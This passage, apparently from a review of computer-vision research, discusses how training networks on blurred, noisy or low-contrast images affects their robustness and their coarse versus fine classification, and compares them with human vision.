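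The difference seems to come from how much each network still had to learn. The face network was already close to perfect on its training pictures at a blur of 4 pixels, so sharper pictures hardly changed it. The object network kept improving as the pictures gained detail, and Jang and Tong think this overwrote the features it had used for blurred pictures. Its units shifted towards higher frequencies during training, while the face network's units mostly did not.

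Jang and Tong also trained separate networks to distinguish animate from inanimate things, to classify 116 dog breeds, and to classify 52 bird species. None kept its tolerance of strong blur. After the full training sequence, the animate/inanimate network did about as well on blurred pictures as one trained only on clear pictures. A broad task is therefore not enough to make a network keep using low frequencies once finer detail is available.

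This experiment measured coarse and fine accuracy after blur in different networks, with very different numbers of options. Values read off the plots would therefore give only a rough difference between the tasks, and that difference would not measure the gap within one network.

Other studies also suggest that continued exposure matters more than an early start. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) compares two networks, each trained for 500 epochs on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures. The one that had first trained for 250 epochs on blurred pictures alone performed worse. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), blurring 10 to 20% of the training pictures raised accuracy under strong blur from about 20% to more than 80%. Both studies used only one level of labels, so neither measures the gap between coarse and fine classification.

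Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*. They trained networks first on strongly blurred pictures and then on sharper ones, but kept mixing in pictures with earlier levels of blur. In the final stage on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, about 20% of the training pictures were still blurred. This training reduced the average error over 15 kinds of corruption by up to 8.3%, even though those corruptions did not include the Gaussian blur used in training. This study, too, scored only one level of classification.

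A more complete imitation of infant vision may leave a more lasting effect. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gradually increased sharpness, colour and contrast sensitivity during training. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they broke each picture into waves and deleted the weakest ones. As blur increased, the trained network's accuracy roughly followed that of people, while an ordinary network's fell sharply.

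Low contrast early in training increased reliance on shape more than early blur did. When a picture combined one object's shape with another's texture, an ordinary network classified it by shape in 34% of the cases where its answer matched either object. Early blur alone raised this to 41%, early low contrast alone to 73%, and all three changes together to 85%. The strongest waves in a picture tend to carry its overall structure, so deleting the weak ones may force a network to learn shapes. This could preserve accuracy on broad categories with typical outlines, but Lu and colleagues measured accuracy after degradation at only one category level, so the gap can't be calculated.

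Early blur can also improve recognition of clear pictures. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) trained ResNet-50 on basic-level categories, with blur that faded over the first 50 epochs. They then trained it further on clear ImageNet pictures and divided the 1,000 labels by hand into basic and subordinate ones. Starting with blur improved accuracy on both sets of labels.

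The benefit appeared only with greyscale pictures and was less apparent when Jinsi and colleagues used a common method of adjusting the learning rate during training. They did not test the trained networks on blurred pictures. Each ImageNet picture has only one label, so their basic and subordinate scores came from different pictures. The difference between those scores is not a coarse-fine gap, even for clear pictures.

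### Comparing networks with human thresholds

*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) compared how much blur and noise people and networks can tolerate. People watched extremely blurred or noisy pictures from 16 ImageNet categories gradually become clearer. The researchers recorded the level of blur or noise at which the person identified each picture's category. For networks, they recorded the strongest blur or noise at which the answer was still right.

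Training on blurred pictures improved tolerance of both blur and noise. Training on noisy pictures greatly improved tolerance of noise and modestly improved tolerance of blur. Training on pictures with snow, fog or rain helped less, apparently because these degradations were milder. Every network trained on degraded pictures matched the human thresholds better than one trained on ordinary pictures, and the networks trained on noise matched them best.

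*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a different result for a vision transformer. Further training on 10,000 blurred pictures improved its performance on blur but hardly changed its performance on noise, and training on noise did the reverse. The transformer had already been trained on ImageNet's labels, while Parde and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 16 categories, so the type of network, the labels or the amount of training could explain the different results.

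Neither experiment measured a coarse-fine gap, because each used only one set of labels. But the transformer results suggest how this kind of training might affect the gap. The transformer's top-1 accuracy improved more than its top-5 accuracy, which improved more than its top-10 accuracy. For many pictures, the right label must therefore have already been among the likely answers, and training moved it to first place. If the other likely answers were mostly from the same broad category, fine accuracy would rise more than coarse accuracy, and the gap would shrink. Superordinate labels had the opposite effect in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues. A researcher could check whether the gap shrank by grouping the transformer's answers into broad categories and comparing coarse and fine accuracy before and after training.

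### Do ordinary networks have a human-like low-frequency route?

In Bar's theory of human vision, low frequencies quickly produce a rough guess that guides the analysis of detail. A network that works similarly should be able to recognise at least something from low frequencies alone. The ordinary MobileNet's 0% score doesn't rule out a similar process, because the network could have recognised an animal without identifying its species.

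Avberšek and colleagues ran a more informative test with fewer options. They asked 28 people and the three networks to choose among ten very different things, including a hammerhead shark, a sports car and red wine. On pictures with only the lowest frequencies, people were almost three times as accurate as the ordinary network, but the network trained on the mixture was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people. Since the options were so different, confusion between similar species can't fully explain the ordinary network's weakness.

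The researchers also combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. Changing the low-frequency picture had little effect on the ordinary network's activity, but changing the high-frequency picture had a large one. This was true in a middle layer as well as near the output, so the last layer was not just discarding a strong low-frequency signal. However, the set contained only 18 pictures, and a small group of units could still have carried such a signal.

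Ordinary networks can use fairly low frequencies when the task is easy enough. In experiments by De Cesarei and colleagues, ResNet-50 could usually separate animals from vehicles using detail up to about 20 cycles per picture. An ordinary network that still recognizes an animal in a mildly blurred photograph may be relying on the intermediate detail that remains, so its advantage in coarse classification is poor evidence of a route like the one in Bar's theory.

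The weakness comes largely from training, since the same MobileNet design reached 32% on the blurriest pictures when they were kept in the training mixture. People have a lifetime of similar practice, because objects that are out of focus or at the edge of vision are always blurred. Their better performance could therefore come from experience, a special processing route or both.

Success after mixed training is not evidence of a separate route either, because the mixed network responded to both low and high frequencies in the same layers and may have used many of the same units for both. To test for a separate route, a researcher could switch off the units that respond most to low frequencies and measure coarse and fine accuracy on clear and blurred pictures. If coarse accuracy fell much more than fine accuracy even on clear pictures, the network would have something closer to the proposed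 human route.
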